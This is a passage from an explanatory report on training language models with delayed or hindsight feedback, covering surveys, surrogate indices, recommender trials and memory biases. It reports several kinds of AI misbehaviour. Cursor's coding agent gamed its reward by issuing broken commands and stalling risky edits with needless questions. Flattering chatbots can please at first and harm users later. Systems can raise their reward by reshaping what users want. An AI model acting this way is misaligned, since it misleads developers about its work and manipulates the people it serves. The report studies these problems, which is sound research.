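Another of their experiments shows how outcomes can lead people to trust the worse decision-maker. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards for them both, and that each would win $20 for every red card. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, which is half red, or from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate started with the mystery deck, then switched to the ordinary one.

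Switching makes sense after a black card, because the mystery deck may be short of red cards, but staying is better after a red card. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing. A model trained on these judgements would learn to copy the worse decision.

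The bias also appeared in a much larger replication. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people one version each of the bypass case. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Most of them, unlike the students, thought the outcome should count, so part of the effect may reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good. But the 44 who thought it should not count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96).

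A developer can reduce this error by simulating the same decision many times, which is impossible in real life. In the example of the students rating the physician, if a rater sees one simulated operation and the patient dies, the advice to operate loses 0.90 points. If the developer averages the ratings over many simulated patients, of whom 8% die, the average is 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × (−0.05) = 0.78. The advice then loses only 0.07 points, and it loses about the same amount every time.

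Averaging simulated outcomes is especially important when raters compare two answers. Suppose one answer recommends an investment that gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 20 points the other time. The investment is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 points on average, so advising against it, which is worth 0, is the better answer. But a rater who sees one simulated outcome will prefer the investment 90% of the time. More comparisons like this would not help, because each one records only which answer won, not by how much. If the rater sees the average of 20 simulated outcomes instead, the investment looks better only if none of the 20 is a loss, which happens 12% of the time.

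The formula for hindsight value averages over possible states of the world, and the method approximates that average by sampling many outcomes during training. But a comparison between two single outcomes can fail to record how bad a rare disaster is, so a developer would need to average over outcomes before comparing.

Averaging will not fully correct for raters who treat a death as stronger evidence against the advice than it is. It also relies on the simulator to get the odds right, because a simulator that underestimates the risk of surgery will make reckless advice look sound. The shopping experiments could not test any of this properly, since luck has little effect on whether a television is 8K.

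### Work since the first experiments

No independent team appears to have replicated the shopping results. Work from 2026 supports parts of the reasoning behind them, mostly through argument. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that judgements collected in a single session favour replies that soothe and agree over ones that serve people's longer-term interests.

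*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of behaviour by imagining how it will probably continue, and that their preference can reverse if they expect it to end badly. This fits the idea that an immediate rating is partly a forecast. The paper's solution is to interpret each preference as a judgement of how close the behaviour came to the best available alternative, rather than to show the rater what happened. If the rater imagined the wrong future, reinterpreting the rating would not by itself correct the mistake.

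*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters by comparing assistants trained with different ones. Some of these users were language models instructed to role-play, as in the shopping experiments, and one was a model fine-tuned to act as a user. An assistant trained on single replies, with no simulated user, beat every assistant trained with a role-playing user. It won 49.3% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, which is effectively a tie.

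That study shows that a simulated person can seem plausible and still be a poor source to learn from. It simulated conversations rather than their consequences, so it does not show that hindsight simulation fails with a role-playing customer. With a television purchase, the product description limits how wrong the simulated customer can be about the outcome. To check a simulation of the pharmacist's new job, a developer would have to compare the simulated months with what later happened to real people.

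## How can feedback be collected after the outcome is known?

A developer who simulates a person's month in a new job needs records of real months to check the simulation against. The developer can collect these records by asking people after they have acted on an answer, or by observing what they did next. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What it measures | When | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
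| Scheduled follow-up survey | Hindsight rating or remembered utility | A fixed time after the answer | Interruptions, and few replies |
| Follow-up triggered by an event | Hindsight rating | When a sign of the outcome appears | Access to private data such as email |
| Record of what users did next | Choices such as returns, edits and repeated requests | Seconds to months later | Little to collect, much effort to interpret |
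| Randomised trial | The difference an answer or a model makes to a chosen outcome | Weeks or months later | Time, recruitment, and a worse version for some people |

A scheduled survey is the simplest design, but no single interval suits every request. Someone can judge a recipe the same evening, while the pharmacist needs at least a month. She is still predicting the outcome if the survey comes too early, but if it comes too late, she may not remember which answer she followed, and the developer may already have replaced the model that wrote it.

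Waiting for an event can improve the timing of a feedback question, as when BITE waits for a related email. But the event also determines who gets the question. If a booking confirmation triggers a question about travel advice, people who gave up on the trip because the advice was useless will never see the question.

Developers can collect records of behaviour from every user without asking them questions. Edits are among the more informative records because they show what the user wanted instead. A developer can treat an edited draft as an example to imitate, as a preference for the new text over the old, or as a reward. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) found that no single method was always best and that a combination worked best in two test domains. But a user who sends a drafted email unchanged and regrets it the next day leaves the same record as one who stays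 happy with it.

Only a randomised trial shows what difference an answer made, and small differences require large trials. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. A difference of 0.20, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction, requires 400 people per group. A difference of 0.04 requires 10,000 per group. In either case, all of them have to answer the final survey. Nearly all of Luettgau and colleagues' recruits answered theirs, but ordinary users of a product are much less willing to.

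### When 2% of users answer

Suppose a developer sends a follow-up question to a million users, 60% of whom are satisfied with the advice they got. Only 2% answer, and satisfied users are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who answer | 2.5% | 1.25% | 2% |
| Answers | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
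| Weight for each answer | 40 | 80 | |
| Weighted answers | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the survey, 15,000 of the 20,000 respondents (75%) are satisfied, which is 15 points too high. The result looks very precise because the usual margin of error for 20,000 answers is only 0.6 points. Sending the question to ten million users would shrink that margin but not the 15-point error. If dissatisfied users had been the ones more likely to answer, by the same ratio, the survey would have shown 43% satisfied.

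This error does not always cancel out when a developer compares two models. Suppose a second model satisfies only 50% of its users. With the same response pattern, it scores 67% and still ranks below the first. But if its dissatisfied users tend to leave the product, its satisfied users might be four times as likely as its dissatisfied ones to answer. The second model would then score 80% and look better than the first.

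Weighting corrects the error by counting each answer as many times as there are users it represents. One in 40 satisfied users and one in 80 dissatisfied users answered, so each satisfied answer counts 40 times and each dissatisfied answer counts 80 times. The weighted result is exactly 60%.

The developer does not have the response rates this correction needs, because calculating them requires knowing how many of the users who did not respond were satisfied, which is what the survey was meant to discover. In practice, developers weight answers by user characteristics they can observe. In *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta weighted 63,708 survey answers from 18 countries so that respondents resembled users in general on age, region, activity and time on the platform.

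Weighting responses by user characteristics works if satisfied and dissatisfied people with the same characteristics are equally likely to answer. Otherwise it may remove little of the error. Suppose that half of the million users are frequent users, 80% of them satisfied, and half are occasional users, 40% of them satisfied. If the response rates in the table apply within both groups, 89% of the frequent users who answer will be satisfied, and 57% of the occasional users who answer. Giving the groups equal weight produces an estimate of 73%, which removes only 2 of the 15 points of error.

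A better remedy is to choose some of the silent users at random and try hard to get their answers, for example by paying or telephoning them. Here, 59.7% of the 980,000 silent users are satisfied. If nearly everyone in the sample answers, 1,000 responses are enough to estimate that figure to within about 3 points. The developer can then combine it with the original answers to estimate overall satisfaction: 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 59.7% = 60%. This is more accurate than using only the 20,000 volunteers, 75% of whom are satisfied.

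### Which answer caused the outcome?

Even when a report is truthful, developers still have to use it to decide how to reward particular answers, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Suppose that after a month the pharmacist rates her satisfaction with the new job at 2 out of 10. By then the chatbot has given her 20 answers about the contract, the commute, handing in her notice and getting on with her manager.

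If the average user reports 6, the simplest rule gives all 20 answers a reward of −4, although perhaps only one of them did any harm. These errors average out over many users, because good answers also appear in months that go well. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points and one answer changes it by 0.1, the developer needs about 6,400 people for each version of that answer to detect the effect.

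Another rule assigns all the credit or blame for an outcome to the last answer before it. In her case, that could penalise sound advice about a difficult manager in a job she should never have taken.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotify's rule for crediting podcast recommendations. A recommendation gets credit for two months of listening only if the user clicks on it and starts to listen. If the user ignores it and later finds the same podcast through a search, the recommendation gets no credit. The rule is easy to apply, but it misses influence that takes time, such as advice that someone rejects at first and follows a week later.

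Randomisation gives a fairer estimate of how an answer affects later satisfaction. The developer picks one answer from a user's month, randomly shows the user one of two versions, and changes nothing else. The average difference in later satisfaction between users who saw each version is the effect of seeing one rather than the other, including any effect on what users asked next.

In a simulation, a developer can also run the same history more than once. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does this with a language model that runs a simulated small business, where a decision about stock may not pay off until much later. The method replays the business up to a morning between day 60 and day 85, then lets the model continue from there four times. All four continuations share the same past and the same random events afterward, so any difference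 in their results must come from what the model did after that morning. Replay narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because any decision after that morning could have caused the difference. It also can't be used for real events such as the pharmacist's month.

### Predicting a late outcome from early signals

Collecting late outcomes takes a long time even when everybody answers. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, also called the surrogate index, for estimating a late effect without waiting for it. The method needs two datasets. The older one contains early signals *S*, background characteristics *X* and the late outcome *Y*. The other comes from a new experiment and contains the early signals and who got which version, but not *Y*, because the experiment has not run long enough.

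The older data supply a prediction of the late outcome, which is the index itself:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x]$$

The analyst then calculates this prediction for everybody in the experiment and compares the two groups. If chance alone decided who got the new version (*W* = 1) and who got the old one (*W* = 0), the estimated effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0]$$

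The method relies on two further assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the early signals capture the version's whole effect on the later outcome, so among people with the same signals and background, knowing which version they got would not help predict that outcome. *Comparability* means that the signals predict the later outcome equally well in the old data and the new experiment. Researchers cannot test either assumption with these two data sets, because neither set contains both the version and the later outcome.

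Surrogacy fails when an answer pleases people at first but harms them later. Suppose that in a chatbot's older data, each extra point in the rating users give when they read an answer goes with 0.5 points more satisfaction a month later, both on ten-point scales. A new, more flattering model raises the initial ratings by 0.4 points, so the index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points in later satisfaction. But the flattery also makes people less likely to check facts before they act, which lowers their later satisfaction by 0.5 points. The true effect is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 points, and the developer, relying on the index, releases a harmful model.

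A second early signal could prevent this. Suppose the developer also records whether users checked the facts in the first week, and the older data show that checking is worth 2 points. A fall of 25 percentage points in checking then lowers the prediction by 0.5, and the index gives the correct −0.3. But it is hard to know in advance which signals a new kind of answer will affect.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example about advertising. Clicks predict purchases if the older data come from informative advertisements, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second predictor reduces the error.

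Even if the early signals do carry the whole effect, they may share a hidden cause with the later outcome. People with a lot of free time may use a product heavily in the first week and still be using it a year later, so first-week use predicts later use partly because both depend on free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes make an index overestimate late effects, and that early engagement can even rise while later retention falls. Han and colleagues' check on hearts has this weakness, because people who give more hearts tend to stay, but training a model to earn hearts may not necessarily make people stay.

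The method has done well where researchers could compare it with the real outcome. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which assigned people at random and followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. With only the first 18 months of Riverside data and a prediction fitted to people in three other places, the index estimate was 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect seen in the first 18 months would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points. But with only the first three months of data, the index estimate was 1.1 points.

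*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success, this time with a company's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months alone did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

In both of these tests, the early signals included the outcome itself measured over a shorter period, such as early employment used to predict later employment. A rating given at the time of reading is a weaker basis for prediction because it comes before the outcome has begun. A developer would have better grounds for using satisfaction after a week to predict satisfaction after three months.

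### How often do early and late effects disagree?

Online platforms have faced this problem for years, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results that appear much later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Experiments typically last between three days and three months. At least seven platforms have run some for longer, but longer experiments take engineering work and keep a better version from some users.

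The experts mostly agreed that a change which helps at first seldom turns out to harm later. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The size of an effect often changes, though. At Pinterest, one change to notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. The experts also found it hard to improve on the short-term version of the outcome they cared about. The job-training result is compatible with these findings, because the experts were mainly asking whether an early result leads to the right decision. The simple estimate of 11.7 points would have led to the right decision, although it was almost twice the true effect.

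Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early effect | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped filtering out low-quality posts, mainly clickbait, for some users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after more than three months |
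| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on the site | More time on the site after a year |

A standard two-week experiment would probably have led to the wrong decision in all three cases. Chatbot flattery may be another of these exceptions because, like clickbait, it appeals to people at once and gives them less than they expected. This is uncertain, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may pose a similar problem.

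Their evidence has two limits. Companies tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long experiments are not a representative sample. The late outcomes are mostly activity and revenue, which reflect decision utility.

The workshop also produced a warning about using any early signal as a target. Suppose that activity on day 7 has always predicted activity on day 60. A company could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7, but the company couldn't infer from that increase that activity on day 60 would rise too. A model trained to raise a surrogate index could similarly find ways to raise it without improving the long-term outcome it is meant to predict.

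### Sixty days of listening at Spotify

Some recommender systems now learn directly from late outcomes. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to, and it measures this by the number of days on which a user plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Its system scores each recommendation by multiplying two predictions:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{discovery} \mid \text{shown}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{active days} \mid \text{discovery}]$$

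If 10% of users would try a show and listen on 3 days, it scores 0.3. If 6% would try another show and listen on 8 days, that show scores 0.48 and ranks higher.

The second prediction is hard to make for new shows, since nobody has a 60-day record with a show that came out last week. In an earlier paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) proposed learning from the part of the 60 days that has already passed. The system first uses older shows with complete records to estimate how listening in the first days relates to listening later. It then gives each new show a typical estimate and revises it every day as the show's first listeners return or stay away.

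The revised estimate is an average of the old one and the new evidence, weighted by how reliable each is. Suppose that shows of a certain type typically get 6 active days, and that the early listeners to a new one are behaving as though they will reach 10. If 25 listeners provide as much information as the starting estimate, the system predicts 8 days. With 100 listeners the new evidence gets four times the weight, and the prediction rises to 9.2. (The real method tracks all 60 days together, which this example ignores.)

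Zhang and colleagues report a two-month trial of this method on a system that serves hundreds of millions of people. The control version used the same formula but learned only from complete 60-day records.

| Change per recommendation shown, compared with waiting 60 days | New shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Active days over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
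| Minutes listened over 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

A company that judged the new method by discoveries across all shows would have rejected it. In simulations based on Spotify's data, a system that learned only from whether users returned on the second day kept making poor choices however long it ran.

The results are strong evidence that partial outcomes are useful, but similar results would be harder to get with a chatbot. Thousands of people hear the same podcast, so the first listeners can show what later ones will do. A chatbot may write its advice to the pharmacist only once, so a developer would have to group answers by kind, such as career advice that mentions a drawback and career advice that does not, and hope that answers within a group have similar effects.

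### Asking people what they want to see

Other platforms have tried to measure satisfaction more closely by asking users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The study collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, mostly by predicting what the person would react to, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

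Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The political tweets that held people's attention were therefore not the ones they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets, about 20 in all, by these answers. The new top ten tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Nobody used this ranking on the real site, so the study does not show whether people would have been happier with it after a month. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the news feeds young adults put together for themselves resembled a feed designed to maximise engagement less than randomly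 ordered feeds did.

*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked a random share of viewers how well a video matched their interests, trained a model to predict the answers, and added the prediction to its existing ranking. In a trial with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The rise in engagement is more informative than the better ratings, which were expected because Meta had trained the system to predict answers to such a survey. Meta says that retention also improved.

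People answer all these surveys while viewing the content or soon afterwards. Their answers are more considered than quick reactions, but they still come before the outcome is known. Bakhshi and colleagues asked people whether they were likely to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, so the answers were predictions. These answers forecast who would come back the next day better than likes or other survey questions did, and using them in the ranking improved retention in a 14-day trial. People may therefore be fairly good at predicting what they will do tomorrow, but that is easier than predicting how they will feel in a month.

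### Training language models on what happens next

Nobody appears to have trained a language model on ratings that people gave weeks after following its advice. The closest work uses simulated consequences or signals that arrive sooner.

Coding tools can collect feedback after the outcome by checking whether programmers keep a change or undo it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on how people respond to its work. In a live comparison, the trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of the company's account, the training uses billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real use and produces a new version every five hours. At that pace, most of the feedback must come within hours of the edit.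 If a user found a bug a month later, the company would have long since replaced the version that wrote it.

An earlier Cursor model suggested code as people typed and learned from whether they accepted each suggestion. Cursor could deploy a version and collect data for the next one in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Whether an edit is still in the code later is a better signal than whether someone accepts it, because the programmer has had a chance to run the code.

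Even so, Composer learned to raise its score without improving its work. It issued broken commands, which avoided negative rewards, and put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Training on what users do next therefore needs the same checks for exploitation as training on ratings.

Meta has worked at a larger scale with chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions, the last eight of which were released publicly. The main reward came from trained raters who compared answers. Meta also predicted whether a user would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to choose training examples. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth.

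The method's stated goal was to increase engagement, and the trials show that it did, but a week is too short to tell whether users were glad of the extra conversation. Nie and colleagues found that the behavioural signals were noisy even after heavy filtering, and they say it is still an open question how to use them well in reinforcement learning.

The simulated businesses in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* have much longer delays but involve no real people. The study used reinforcement learning to train one open model with 27 billion parameters on four businesses, with a fifth business used for development and a sixth kept for a single final test. Before this training, improved written instructions about stock and wholesalers had already raised the model's return by $959 on average. A developer who wants to learn from late outcomes should therefore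 check how much of the gain is available from telling the model the lessons from past outcomes.

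## Is later satisfaction a better standard than the choice made at reading time?

People who judge an answer after seeing the outcome know things they didn't know when they read it. But they still have to remember what happened and judge how the answer affected it, and people make systematic mistakes in both. For some requests, satisfaction is the wrong measure even when people report it accurately.

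### How people remember an episode

Much of the evidence about these memory errors comes from studies of pain. According to the *peak-end rule*, a person's remembered utility is close to the average of an episode's most intense and final moments. *Duration neglect* is the related finding that an episode's length makes little or no difference to how people remember it.

Suppose that a patient has two medical examinations and reports pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10.

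| | Pain each minute | Total | Peak | End | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short examination | 2, 5, 8, 7 | 22 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Long examination | 2, 5, 8, 7, 4, 1 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

The long examination repeats the short one and adds two minutes of pain, so it causes more pain in total, but the rule predicts that the patient will remember the long one as milder.

In the colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, patients' peak-end scores correlated at 0.67 with their later ratings of the whole procedure. The procedure's length correlated at only 0.03 with those ratings, although it varied widely around an average of 23 minutes.

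The doctors neglected duration too. Their opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic barely correlated with the length of the procedure (0.05). A rater who reads a simulation of someone else's month might make the same mistake.

Another experiment shows that these memories can affect choices. Thirty-two people held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more as the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one. But people who compare descriptions of the two trials almost always prefer the shorter one, so the participants were not acting on a considered wish for a gentle ending.

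Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors could use this effect to improve patients' memories. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or an extended one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The doctors opened a sealed envelope with the assignment only when the final stage began, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then.

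| | Ordinary | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain, 0 to 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes, 0 to 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort, 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The averages fit the peak-end rule well. The peak-end score is (8.1 + 2.5) / 2 = 5.3 for the ordinary procedure and (8.0 + 1.7) / 2 = 4.85 for the extended one. The rule therefore predicts that remembered ratings will differ by about 0.45 points, and they differed by 0.5.

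Among individual patients, however, average pain over the whole procedure predicted memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), so their memories reflected more than those two moments. The extended procedures were also less than a minute longer on average, a difference that chance could explain. The trial is therefore good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory of a procedure, but the cold-water experiment is better evidence that people will choose more pain because of that improved memory.

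Over a median of about five years, slightly more patients in the extended group returned for another colonoscopy. This difference could be due to chance, although it was statistically significant after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found. Patients with worse memories of the procedure were less likely to return. Remembered utility can therefore help predict what people will do even when it doesn't match what they felt.

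Kahneman and colleagues note that all their experiments used short episodes that were pleasant or unpleasant throughout, with people in a passive role. The pharmacist's month in her new job is long, active and mixed, so the peak-end rule may describe her memory of it poorly. If the rule does apply, her rating at the end of the month will depend heavily on her worst night and her last few days. A chatbot trained on ratings given after long conversations could similarly learn to end them warmly without improving the rest.

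Kahneman and colleagues also suspect that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction. Brief, intense pleasures may count for more in their memories than long periods of mild pain. If so, a lack of regret does not show that an experience was good overall.

### Misjudging what AI contributed

A hindsight rating also depends on what the person thinks would have happened without the answer. In *RLHS*, shoppers could see that a chatbot had misled them about a television. Judging whether help sped up a long piece of work is much harder.

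In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked programmers to make this judgement. The team recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed the tasks first, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each one.

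For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results were equivalent to the following:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

After doing the work themselves, the programmers changed their estimate by only 4 minutes, though it had been off by 43 minutes, so experience corrected less than a tenth of the error. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

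The programmers were estimating time, not rating their satisfaction. Someone could enjoy their work more with AI even if it took longer, and a high rating would then accurately reflect their experience. But if they rated the AI highly because they thought it had saved time, the rating would contain the same error as their time estimate.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

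These estimates probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

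In another pilot, everyone had AI, so nobody faced unaided work they might want to avoid. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had participants spend up to eight hours speeding up a program for training models, using one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-times speed-up is relative to the older model and doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

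People's own estimates of how much AI helps them have grown. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But the medians for three different questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for a project that doesn't need one.

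METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the misjudgements in the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Seven extreme cases are weak evidence about the typical respondent, whose estimate may be about right.

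### Should experience replace choice?

Errors in later reports are a measurement problem that better questions could reduce. An older disagreement is about whether experienced utility is the right standard even when researchers can measure it well.

The case for using experienced utility in public policy begins with the errors people make when predicting their own feelings. To value a quieter neighbourhood, a government might ask residents how much they would pay for less noise. Projection bias and focalism could both make them overestimate how much the noise will bother them. Measuring how people feel in quiet and noisy neighbourhoods avoids both errors. One way is the *day reconstruction method*, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and say how they felt during each.

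People often give future harm less weight than present harm when they choose, whereas total utility, a measure of experienced utility, counts a bad hour equally whenever it occurs. Kahneman and colleagues consider this an advantage when judging actions with immediate benefits and delayed harms. Flattering advice that leads to a bad decision would be an example.

Economists who defend choice as the test of welfare can accept all of this and still object that people want things besides happiness, and knowingly give up some happiness to get them. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave people hypothetical decisions, such as one between a better-paid job and a job that allowed more sleep. They asked which option people would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

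The two answers usually matched. When they differed, it was partly because people also cared about a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. The choices were hypothetical and the feelings were predicted, so the study does not show how often people make such sacrifices in practice. But it does show that people who choose the less pleasant option are not always wrong about how they will feel.

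The pharmacist might expect the new job to bring a hard year but accept it because she wants to run a department one day. Suppose she predicts that her satisfaction during that year will be 5 out of 10, compared with 7 in her old job, and later reports a 5. Her prediction was right, but a system rewarded only for later satisfaction would learn to advise people like her to stay in their old jobs. Recording her prediction when she chooses would distinguish this case from one in which she expected an 8.

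In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) questions the standard on different grounds. Kahneman and colleagues apply the standard only where a "separate value judgment" makes it relevant, and Read examines two conditions that such a judgment might require.

The first is *comprehensiveness*, meaning that the measure captures everything good or bad about how the person feels at the time. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. Someone who is asked at a party how happy they are may report how much they are enjoying the party and leave out their worry about a medical test.

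The second condition is *personal independence*, meaning that an episode adds the same amount to a life whatever else is in that life. Few episodes seem to meet this condition, because people look forward to events, remember them and change as a result. Read discusses Kahneman's story of a man who said that a screech at the end of a recording had ruined a symphony for him. Kahneman answered that it had ruined only his memory of the symphony, since he had already enjoyed most of the music. But the man may still feel annoyed whenever he remembers the screech, and that annoyance is also part of his experience.

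Read provisionally concludes that there may be few cases in which anyone can confidently apply the standard to less than a whole life, and that applying it to a whole life would require measures that do not yet exist. This is a serious objection to judging the pharmacist's decision conclusively by the total utility of one month, because that month may affect her next ten years. It is a weaker objection to a randomised comparison of two kinds of advice, which can show that one group felt better during the month even though it does not measure everything that matters. The objection also does not favour the reading-time choice, which rests on even less information about those ten years.

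Kahneman did not keep to his 1997 position. Frijters (2024) writes in *Happiness fast and slow?* that Kahneman came to believe that the story people tell about their lives is what matters. On that view, the pharmacist's opinion of her year as a whole could matter more than the sum of her moods, and the peak-end pattern would not necessarily be an error. But the story can still contain factual mistakes, as the programmers' estimates did.

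### When the system changes what satisfies people

A model rewarded for a person's later satisfaction can raise its reward by bringing about an outcome that suits the person, or by changing the person so that the outcome suits them.

Suppose a student wants to become a good writer. One chatbot coaches him for six months. Another writes everything for him and encourages him to see writing as a chore. These invented scores show how he would judge the results by his original standards and by the standards he has at the end:

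| | Coaching | Writing everything for him |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction by his original standards | 7 | 3 |
| Satisfaction by his standards after six months | 7 | 8 |

A system rewarded for his satisfaction after six months would learn to take over his writing. By then he would no longer want what he wanted at the start, though he would not be misremembering anything and might have all the facts.

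*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that when a system can affect people's preferences, training methods that treat those preferences as fixed can implicitly reward the system for changing them in ways people may not want.

Judging every outcome by the student's original standards would prevent the second chatbot from gaining in this way. But if coaching had led him to love poetry, which he had never cared about before, that change would not count as a benefit by his original standards, although most people would regard it as a good result of education. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each either permits some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

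They also find that limiting how far ahead a system optimises can help only partly. This is a problem for delayed feedback, because a longer delay gives the user more time to discover that an answer was bad but also gives the system more time to benefit from changing what the user wants.

Studies by Shi and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues provide some evidence that talking to an AI can make people more interested in doing so again. Those models weren't trained to have this effect, and nobody has tested whether training on later satisfaction would make it larger.

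People's standards can also change without any influence from the system, because people adapt to bad circumstances. Suppose the pharmacist's new hospital regularly leaves her alone on shifts that should have two pharmacists, and a chatbot advises her to accept it. After a month she rates her satisfaction at 3 out of 10. After a year the shifts are still badly staffed, but she rates her satisfaction at 7 because she has stopped expecting a colleague.

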